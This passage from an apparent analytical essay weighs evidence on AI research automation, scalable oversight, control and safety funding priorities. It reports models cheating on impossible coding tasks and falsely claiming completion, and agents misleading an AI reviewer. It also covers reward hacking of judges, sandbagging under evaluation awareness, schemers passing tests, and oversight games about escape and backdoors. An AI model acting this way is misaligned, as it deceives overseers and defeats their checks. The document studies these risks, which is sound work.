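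Open-world evaluations are most useful as early warnings. One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. These evaluations are also poor at ranking models, because results can vary more between two runs of the same agent than between different agents.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to the question that most divides the two camps. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would grade conference submissions.

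The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The failures were mostly failures of judgement:

- The agents proposed directions much like the original authors' own, then rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets.
- They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards.
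- When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of fixing it. In dozens of rounds of revision, no AI review recommended acceptance.
- They spent less than half of their budget for model use and ignored instructions on time and page length.

A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all of these failures. But two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the study, have a public position to defend. They and their co-authors released the reviews, and the agents' records for the paper that has since become public, so others can check the judgements.

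The result fits both Narayanan's argument that AI takes over carrying out work before making decisions and AI 2027, in which AI automates programming before research. How quickly the failures disappear would help separate the two views. Researchers can track this by repeating the method on each new model with fresh unpublished papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5. If those models still made the same mistakes, that would support the normal-technology view. Accepted papers from agents working alone would be strong evidence for the superintelligence view.

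### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies have much better evidence than outsiders about how much AI is speeding up AI research, but most of what they publish is hard to interpret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The trend is clearly upward, but research progress may not have increased as much as the amount of code.

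Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution is large enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. In their model, that happens if

(return to research) × (research gain from better AI) × (AI gain from better algorithms) > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power. The return to research is the growth rate of this efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Better algorithms raise that score by about 6.5 points.

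For progress to keep accelerating on its own, each extra point on the index must therefore make AI research more than about 15% (1/6.5) more productive. Based on gains reported among engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives about 0.6, below the required 1. They think this product has been rising, though, and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

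The answer depends heavily on uncertain inputs. One cited estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the measured 9% would be above it. If efficiency grew threefold but research effort grew sixfold because companies now run so many coding agents, the threshold would be about 25%. A funder shouldn't treat the gap between the measured 9% and the 15% threshold as a settled result for either view.

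Fast progress alone would not show which future is arriving. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying process can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that a real acceleration could be temporary. For example, if software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. AI could also get much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work, in which case a laboratory could look like the start of AI 2027 while the wider economy looked normal.

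Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest experiments to measure how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. It is also unclear how far extra staff can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Companies could test this by randomly varying how much of each their teams get, but that would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Most of these figures can come only from the companies, though outsiders can help analyse them.

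### Slow adoption and what it can show

Adoption figures still look much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI writes most software code, but Narayanan told Mounk that the number of employed software engineers was still growing, though perhaps more slowly than before.

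The survey of executives is good evidence about how quickly AI has spread, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. AI 2027 also predicts gradual adoption before strong AGI, so the executives' answers are likely on both views. The survey covers the past three years, so it also provides little evidence about models that are a few months old. By the time adoption figures clearly contradicted the normal-technology view, there might be little time left to change research plans. Slow adoption would be more informative if AI companies had automated most of their own research and the rest of the economy had still barely changed.

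### Agreeing in advance on what would count

The disputes over forecasting and persuasion show how easily people can reinterpret a prediction after the result is known. The two camps could reduce this problem by writing down their tests and thresholds beforehand. For example, they could agree on a set of political questions and the margin by which an AI working alone would have to beat a chosen team of trained forecasters with AI tools. Each side would then state how likely it thought that result was. If their estimates were close, the test would not be worth running to tell the two futures apart.

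Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this sort of collaboration between researchers with different worldviews. Shadow evaluations would suit it well because the AI 2027 team could help choose the questions and reviewers for the next round, and both groups could forecast the scores.

Tests of AI's research ability can also do harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that leading evaluation platforms are also used for training, so a public test of research skill could help companies build the capability it was meant to warn about. Keeping some tasks private reduces that risk and makes the results more trustworthy. But a model that recognised it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, could still deliberately do badly. On the superintelligence view, this would be the most dangerous kind of error, because AI would look normal when people most needed to know that it wasn't.

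## Whether work on today's systems carries over to superhuman ones

Better measurements could show that superintelligence is coming, but not whether existing safety methods would work on it. Researchers can only test those methods on the models they have. If the methods fail on much more capable systems, work that looks useful on both views may help only if AI is a normal technology.

### The objection that there may be no second try

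Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that people must align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a related argument. It points out that scientists often judge badly, but later experiments usually expose the mistake. For example, physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to give it up. In alignment, a mistake could instead be exposed by a catastrophe.

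The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers develop safety methods on systems whose failures people can survive.
2. A system able to overpower people would differ from those systems in ways that could defeat the methods.
3. Nobody can safely find out by trial, because one failure of such a system could be permanent.
4. People might therefore discover that their methods don't work only when it is too late to repair them.

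The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Engineers don't melt down a working nuclear reactor to test its containment building either, but they can trust calculations and smaller tests because the same physics applies. A safety test on a weak model is a poor guide to a strong model that can do something the weak one can't, such as recognise that it is being tested.

Suppose a monitor has caught every planted attack in tests of 20 successive models. If the next model is like the others, the chance of another success is 21/22, or about 95%, by a simple statistical rule. If the next model is the first that can tell planted attacks from real opportunities, the 20 successes provide almost no evidence about how well the monitor will work.

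### Repairing methods as AI improves

One reply is that capability may rise gradually enough for people to notice when a method starts to fail and repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of self-driving cars. Developers improved the cars by testing them in more realistic conditions and learning from the results, but safety concerns limited each expansion, and the process took more than two decades. Society can also repair its rules after a failure. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators responded with new curbs on trading.

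Many faults in current models are visible. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Researchers can easily study faults this common and check whether a repair works.

AI 2027 also expects continuous progress, but its team told Asterisk that progress would accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. If a repair takes six months and new models arrive once a year, developers can finish it before the next release. If models arrive every two months, three more generations will be out by the time the repair is ready, unless the company delays them.

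Repair also depends on people noticing the failure. Bowkis and colleagues worry that training on human feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 90% of the noticeable ones and none of the others, 28 remain, and reviewers would miss 20 of them. The model makes far fewer mistakes, but the share that reviewers would miss has risen from 20% to 71%.

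Gradual progress is therefore a good reason to expect that failures will be fixed if they appear early and openly. It is a much weaker reason to expect fixes for failures that a model can hide, or that appear only once the model is capable enough to do serious damage.

### Supervising work that people cannot check alone

Scalable oversight is research into how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise systems that know more than they do. The supervisor might get help from an AI critic, break a hard question into easier ones, or judge a debate between two AIs. Researchers hope that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. Someone who could not find the mistake in a long proof might still recognise it once a critic points to the line.

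*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

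Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. They did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, a setup researchers call consultancy. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate helped, but a coin toss would be right half the time, so 57.6% is far too low to rely on for an important decision.

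Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall could have been chance. The inconsistency is a problem for companies that want to automate oversight, because people can't read enough debates to supervise a model's whole training.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for mixed results like these. It used programming and logic problems to compare judges who saw a critic's arguments with judges who heard only from the model that proposed the answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's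 opening position, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check both conditions before relying on a debate.

Training is a harder test because a model gets many chances to learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind with difficult maths problems. One model played both sides:

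1. As the solver, it wrote a solution.
2. As the critic, it read the solution and argued against it.
3. A weaker model judged the solution eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model with an answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by not having the answers:

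(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The gain in peak accuracy is small. The stability is more useful because, without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though the limit also prevented useful explanations. They could see the problem and confirm the fix because maths problems have known answers, which nobody will have when judging whether a superintelligence is safe.

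Companies may not be relying on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a more capable system. They had language models play four games in which one side, the guard, tries to stop or catch the other. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess:

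chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the guard's skill at the game and H is its opponent's. A guard 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared each model's skill at each game with its general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used this to estimate how guards would do against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

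| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely better than guessing. All four estimates also assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, and the estimates assume that people use the best number of intermediate steps.

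Intermediate steps help only if the game favours the guard. Suppose the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. This table gives the chance of success in a game that favours neither side, and in one where the guard has a 400-point advantage against an equally able opponent.

| Number of steps | Neither side favoured | Guard favoured by 400 points |
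|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |

In the game that favours the guard, two steps do better than one because the guard has a 76% chance of success at each, or about 58% (0.76 × 0.76) across both. If the guard has no advantage, each extra step adds another chance to fail. This also limits the argument from gradual progress, because small increases in capability do not make oversight safe if the overseer is at a disadvantage each time.

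In debate and the wargames, guards improved as general ability rose, while their opponents barely did. In the backdoor code game, ability helped the attacker more, though stronger models mainly got better at writing backdoors that worked rather than at hiding them. Designers may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight that get easier as both sides improve.

The 9.4% figure comes from a study in which researchers instructed models to misbehave in simplified games, so it is not an estimate of the chance of controlling a real superintelligence. Playing an AI that escapes is very different from escaping, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier. The results are better evidence that the outcome depends on the task than they are of the odds in any real case.

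### Letting AI do the safety research

Another reply is that today's methods may never have to control a superintelligence. They might only need to work until AI systems can do trustworthy safety research and develop better methods for their successors. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) suggests that AI systems could do a huge amount of work on testing and improving oversight, including ways to detect and prevent scheming.

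There is now some evidence that AI agents can do part of alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a wider set of ten problems, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and invented facts (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

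For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. They read the research literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use test data, and another AI checked their code before it ran.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

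share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

If a model's score rises from 40% to 85%, it closes 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. The researchers combined results from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of only 20%.

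In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human ideas, but Anthropic reports that the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human one.

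The experiment most relevant to superintelligence used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. On an automated audit, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet was only slightly weaker than the early Opus, and it was optimising for the same kind of audit. The early Opus had also already received some alignment training.

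The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewing its proposal. The monitor caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, so it might miss more if future models reveal less of their reasoning.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that researchers can already measure. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they measured only a few of the abilities that the training might have damaged. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing fixes would be slow. Progress on capabilities could then outpace progress on alignment, because capabilities are easier to measure.

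### Errors that a safety assessment could miss

Bowkis and colleagues think the hardest part of safety research lies outside tasks like these. It is deciding whether good test results mean that the next model is safe, and there is no known correct answer to check that judgement against. AIs doing this research could get it wrong even if they weren't scheming. They might make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, produce more work than people can review, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

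Ten correct studies can support a misleading conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer. An honest model passes every study, while a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, passing all ten reduces the chance that the model is a schemer to about one in 9,200. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass them all. Passing all ten then reduces the chance to only about one in 90, roughly a hundred times higher than if the studies were independent.

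Scalable oversight doesn't yet solve this. Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions makes each one easier, but someone still has to combine the answers, and current methods have no good way to account for what the answers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions where experts know the answer and the supervisors don't, or on finished research that a model hasn't seen.

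The plan to automate safety research makes work on current systems more valuable, because the first AI systems to do that research will probably resemble today's. Monitoring could catch those systems cheating, and honesty training could make their reports more reliable. But the plan will succeed only if people can trust the systems' judgement as well as their experiments, and almost all the evidence so far is about experiments.

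### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that people will face a system that outclasses them. They consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, with the help of AI tools. Limits on access, independent checks and well-defended targets would also restrain a system whose training had failed.

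Such defences can be strong when combined. Suppose a misaligned system must get past three independent barriers, each of which stops 90% of attempts. Only one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, and a failed attempt could alert people to the danger. But if a more capable system got past each barrier half the time, one attempt in eight would succeed. As with redundant agents, barriers built on copies of one model may also fail together.

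AI 2027 raises the concern that outside defences would fail against superhuman AI, and some evidence supports part of this concern. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past barriers that OpenAI thought would hold, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters. A defence that relies on a person to approve requests is weaker if the system can persuade that person. But neither case involved a superhuman system defeating carefully built defences, so neither shows that such defences are hopeless.

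Researchers have begun to design controls on the assumption that the AI will try to defeat them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that developers can now apply such controls to running agents, but that nobody has made a complete case that the controls make a powerful, possibly misaligned system safe to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say they do not know what would come after the world their essay describes, in which AI is far more advanced than today's. They compare their position to that of people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Their argument is a good reason to build outside defences now, but it is not evidence that those defences would hold against the kind of system AI 2027 warns about, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect to face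 one.

### What is most likely to carry over

The objection is strongest against claims that a particular method will keep a superintelligence safe. Other results of the same research depend less on how capable the AI is.

Much of the software should remain useful, because developers will still need to record what agents do, isolate experiments, revoke access and run thousands of tests. If a monitor stops working, they can connect a new one to the existing logging system. Chen and colleagues have released the system that ran their automated researchers, so others can use it on new problems.

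Individual tests will stop being useful sooner than the ways of checking them. Models may learn to recognise the tests, and Chen and colleagues note that researchers have to revise benchmarks as models find them easier. To check a test, researchers can keep some tests hidden, try a method on larger models, and compare a critic's judgement with the judge's. Repeating these checks on every generation of models can also show a method getting weaker before it fails, provided the model doesn't hide the decline.

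Institutions may carry over best, because many of them act on companies rather than on AI systems. An auditor with the right to inspect a laboratory, or a government able to stop a dangerous training run, can act before a superintelligence exists and so doesn't need to outwit one. Both camps agreed in Asterisk that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and that information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents should reach the public quickly. But these institutions have to exist beforehand, and they would need to act within weeks if progress became very fast.

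People trained on today's systems can move to new problems when old methods fail. The automated researchers may reduce the need for people to propose and run experiments, since the agents did no better when they started from a human idea. But people chose the study's ten problems and set its rules. People who have been misled by test results before will be better prepared to choose what AI should investigate next and to question a reassuring result.

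## How researchers and funders should divide their effort

Tools, tests and skills that carry over to more capable systems can still be a poor use of a funder's money, because AI companies might have paid for them anyway. For example, a bank won't buy an agent that fails unpredictably, so the seller has a reason to make it dependable. The relevant measure for a funder is marginal value, the good that one more unit of effort does beyond what others would have done anyway. An agenda that does a lot of good on both views of AI's future may have little marginal value on either.

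### Whether companies would do the work anyway

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, raised this objection to research on robustness, which aims to keep AI systems working when conditions change. He gave ten areas of AI research scores out of 10, which he calls entirely subjective, for how much they could help prevent human extinction or a comparable catastrophe and for how neglected they were. Six of the ten areas follow.

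| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning a user's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how agents decide) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
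| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Companies can't sell AI products that break whenever conditions change, so Critch expected them to fund robustness research themselves. He thought further progress on it would mostly let them deploy AI sooner.

A ranking based on these scores can also go out of date quickly. If a funder multiplies helpfulness by neglect, which Critch doesn't do, interpretability ranks above agent foundations in 2020, 48 to 24, but below it in 2030, 16 to 21.

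Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Critch's post that companies weigh reliability against other qualities when they decide whether to release a product. Suppose a product starts with scores of 50 for both reliability and speed, and gains 4 points of reliability and 6 of speed each month. A company that releases it once reliability reaches 70 will wait five months. Research that adds 10 points of reliability at the start cuts the wait to two and a half months, but the product customers get is no more reliable.

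Now suppose the company releases the product when the two scores add up to 150. Without the research, it again waits five months and releases a product that scores 70 for reliability and 80 for speed. With the research, it waits four months, and the product scores 76 for reliability and 74 for speed. The release still comes earlier, but the product is more reliable.

Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Recent experience fits Christiano's account better, at least for software. Programmers adopted coding assistants despite their errors, and Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases. Critch may still be right about hospitals and banks, which are more likely to insist on a minimum standard of reliability before they buy.

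The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus says that market incentives alone did not prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents, even though researchers had predicted them and had known for years how to mitigate them. This weakens the claim that companies will do whatever safety requires. But it isn't much of an argument for more research, because companies already had the methods and lacked the pressure to use them.

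### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety problems shrink as models become more capable, even if nobody works on them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which ones. The title means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They combined the results of 12 capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the tests so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. These scores accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

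| Test | What a good score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
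| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure calibration. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 using the Brier score and 0.20 using only the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score can still show which of two calibration methods works better on the same model, but it is misleading for comparing models.

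These were models from 2024 or earlier, and later tests give mixed results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Models that did better on a general-knowledge exam also did better on R-Judge overall (a correlation of 0.71), but were hardly better at recognising the safe records (0.16). The second correlation had been 0.85 after the first nine models, so a small sample would have been badly misleading.

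R-Judge's headline score also rewards a model that always answers "unsafe". The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always gives this answer has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

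Results from other benchmarks differ on how much capability improves safety. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), more capable computer-use agents tended to behave more safely, though capability alone was not enough. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's Chatbot Arena rating and its reluctance to use dangerous capabilities. In tests by Wang and colleagues, who describe all their analyses as exploratory, models with more knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

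A funder therefore can't tell from an agenda's name whether ordinary progress will solve the problem. Targeted work does seem to help beyond what ordinary progress achieves. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general improvements in capability would predict.

### When safety research makes models more capable

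Safety research can also make models better at other work. Google DeepMind's debate training, for example, was meant to improve oversight but also made the model better at maths. Such side effects are mostly a bonus if AI is a normal technology, but they could bring the danger sooner if superintelligence is coming.

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Safetywashing*, had earlier recommended choosing problems where researchers can avoid such side effects. In a post from the Pragmatic AI Safety series, he prefers research on honesty to research on truthfulness, because a truthful model also has to be accurate, and making models more accurate is ordinary capability research. He also notes that almost none of the methods for protecting image-recognition systems from deliberately misleading inputs improve their normal accuracy. He rates honesty research and this protective work as equally important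 and tractable, but honesty as much more neglected.

Even honesty research could have side effects. A lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model wasn't using, and developers could then train the model to use it. The Singapore Consensus similarly warns that scalable oversight could help companies build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

A funder who takes both views seriously doesn't have to reject all safety research that might also speed up AI progress. The speed-up matters only to the extent that it exceeds what companies would have achieved anyway. A small grant for better tools to undo an AI agent's actions is unlikely to hasten superintelligence, but a training method that lets agents work alone for weeks might.

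### What companies supply too little of

Companies have least reason to pay for safety work when most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a shared database of AI incidents would cost $2 million a year and save each of five companies $1 million. Together they would save $5 million, but none of them would build it alone. A company that reports its failures also lets its rivals learn from them, and risks lawsuits and bad publicity. The Singapore Consensus recommends shared incident reporting and points out that competing aircraft manufacturers already pool their accident data.

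A company that audits itself chooses the tests and decides what to publish. The Singapore Consensus reports that audits of how whole organisations manage safety are uncommon. It also calls for secure facilities where independent auditors can test a model but can't copy it, and where the developer can't see exactly which tests they run. Keeping the tests secret would make it harder for a company to train its model to pass them.

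Comparisons across laboratories need many models and someone who can test every company's models in the same way. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, those best at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks on another benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A company testing only its own few models could easily have published the false pattern.

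All four of the agendas that both views support include some work of this kind.

| Agenda | What a company has reason to fund | What it may leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Catching costly accidents in its own products | Comparing how easy different companies' models are to monitor |
| Reliability | Making its agents dependable enough to sell | Common measures that customers and regulators can check |
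| Honesty | Reducing the false answers that users notice | Outside tests for false reports that users don't notice |
| Interpretability | Finding faults in its own models before release | Testing auditors on models with planted faults |

Money won't be enough for some of this work. An outside auditor needs access that the company must grant or the law must require, and an incident database is of little use if companies don't report to it. A funder may do more good by paying people to negotiate access, write standards or advise legislators than by paying for another experiment.

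### Subtracting what companies would do

In the invented example of three kinds of research, general work was the safest single agenda, worth 6 if AI is normal and 5 if superintelligence comes. If companies would have done half of it anyway, its marginal value is only 3 and 2.5.

| Choice | Value if AI is normal | Value if superintelligence comes |
|---|---|---|
| All general, with half subtracted | 3 | 2.5 |
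| Half normal-only, half superintelligence-only | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With these figures, splitting effort evenly between the two specialised agendas is now better than general work in both futures, so no probability of superintelligence or degree of caution would justify choosing general work.

If companies would do more than about 9% of general work anyway, one of the specialised agendas has a higher expected value, whatever the probability of superintelligence. Let p be that probability and k the share of general work that nobody else would do. The expected value of general work is then k(6 − p). General work compares best with the specialised agendas when p is 50%, where it is worth 5.5k and each of them is worth 5. It can therefore have the highest expected value only if k is above 5/5.5, or about 91%.

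The comparison so far assumes that companies would do none of the specialised work. If they would also do half of the normal-only work, its payoffs would fall to 4.5 in the normal future and 0.5 in the superintelligence future. A funder could still put two thirds of the money into normal-only work and one third into superintelligence-only work. This would yield 3 in the normal future, matching general work, and about 3.7 in the superintelligence future, beating it. If companies would do half of all three agendas, the original ranking would return, because reducing every payoff by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking.

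However, a funder can choose specific projects instead of funding an average mix of general work. If companies would do only 5% of a programme of independent audits anyway, its payoffs would still be 5.7 and 4.75, and it would have the highest expected value if the chance of superintelligence were between about 47% and 52%. That range is narrow, but the calculation shows why a funder should judge each project by who else would do it instead of funding a whole agenda because it is robust.

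### Research that depends on superintelligence

Some safety research is worth doing mainly if people may soon face a system they can't control. One kind seeks theoretical guarantees, because ordinary testing might be inadequate. Critch gives the example of a powerful operation that people carry out a million times, when a single failure would be catastrophic. To have even a 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe, people would need each operation to be about 99.99994% safe. Nobody could establish that with a few thousand tests, particularly if conditions change.

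Researchers hope to prove limits on how often a system will behave dangerously, or to build it from parts with proven properties. Another proposal is to have an AI with no goals of its own estimate how likely an agent's next action is to break a safety rule, and to block the action if the risk is too high. The Singapore Consensus considers current methods of quantitative verification impractical for the most advanced models.

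If AI is a normal technology, most products won't need such strong guarantees, because people can test them, insure against failures and repair the damage. Some results, such as a permission checker proven correct, would still be useful. But companies have little reason to spend a decade on a theory that may never apply to their products, so additional work on it could be very valuable if superintelligence comes late enough for anyone to finish it.

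Another kind of research would help governments verify a halt. If countries agreed to delay superintelligence, as *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends, each would want to know that the others weren't training it in secret. Features built into AI chips could report who is running what, where and on how large a scale. Confidential computing could hide the other details, so companies wouldn't have to reveal their designs.

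These features would have to be secure, cheap and already installed in data centres by the time governments reached an agreement. Companies are unlikely to pay for a tool whose main purpose is to stop them. If AI is a normal technology, there might never be a halt to verify, although the same chips could help enforce narrower rules.

### Research that depends on AI being normal

On the normal-technology view, much of the harm from AI depends on how employers, schools, hospitals and governments use it. Research on labour could show which workers are losing jobs or bargaining power and what support helps them. Research on market concentration could show whether a few companies are gaining control over models, chips or customers' data.

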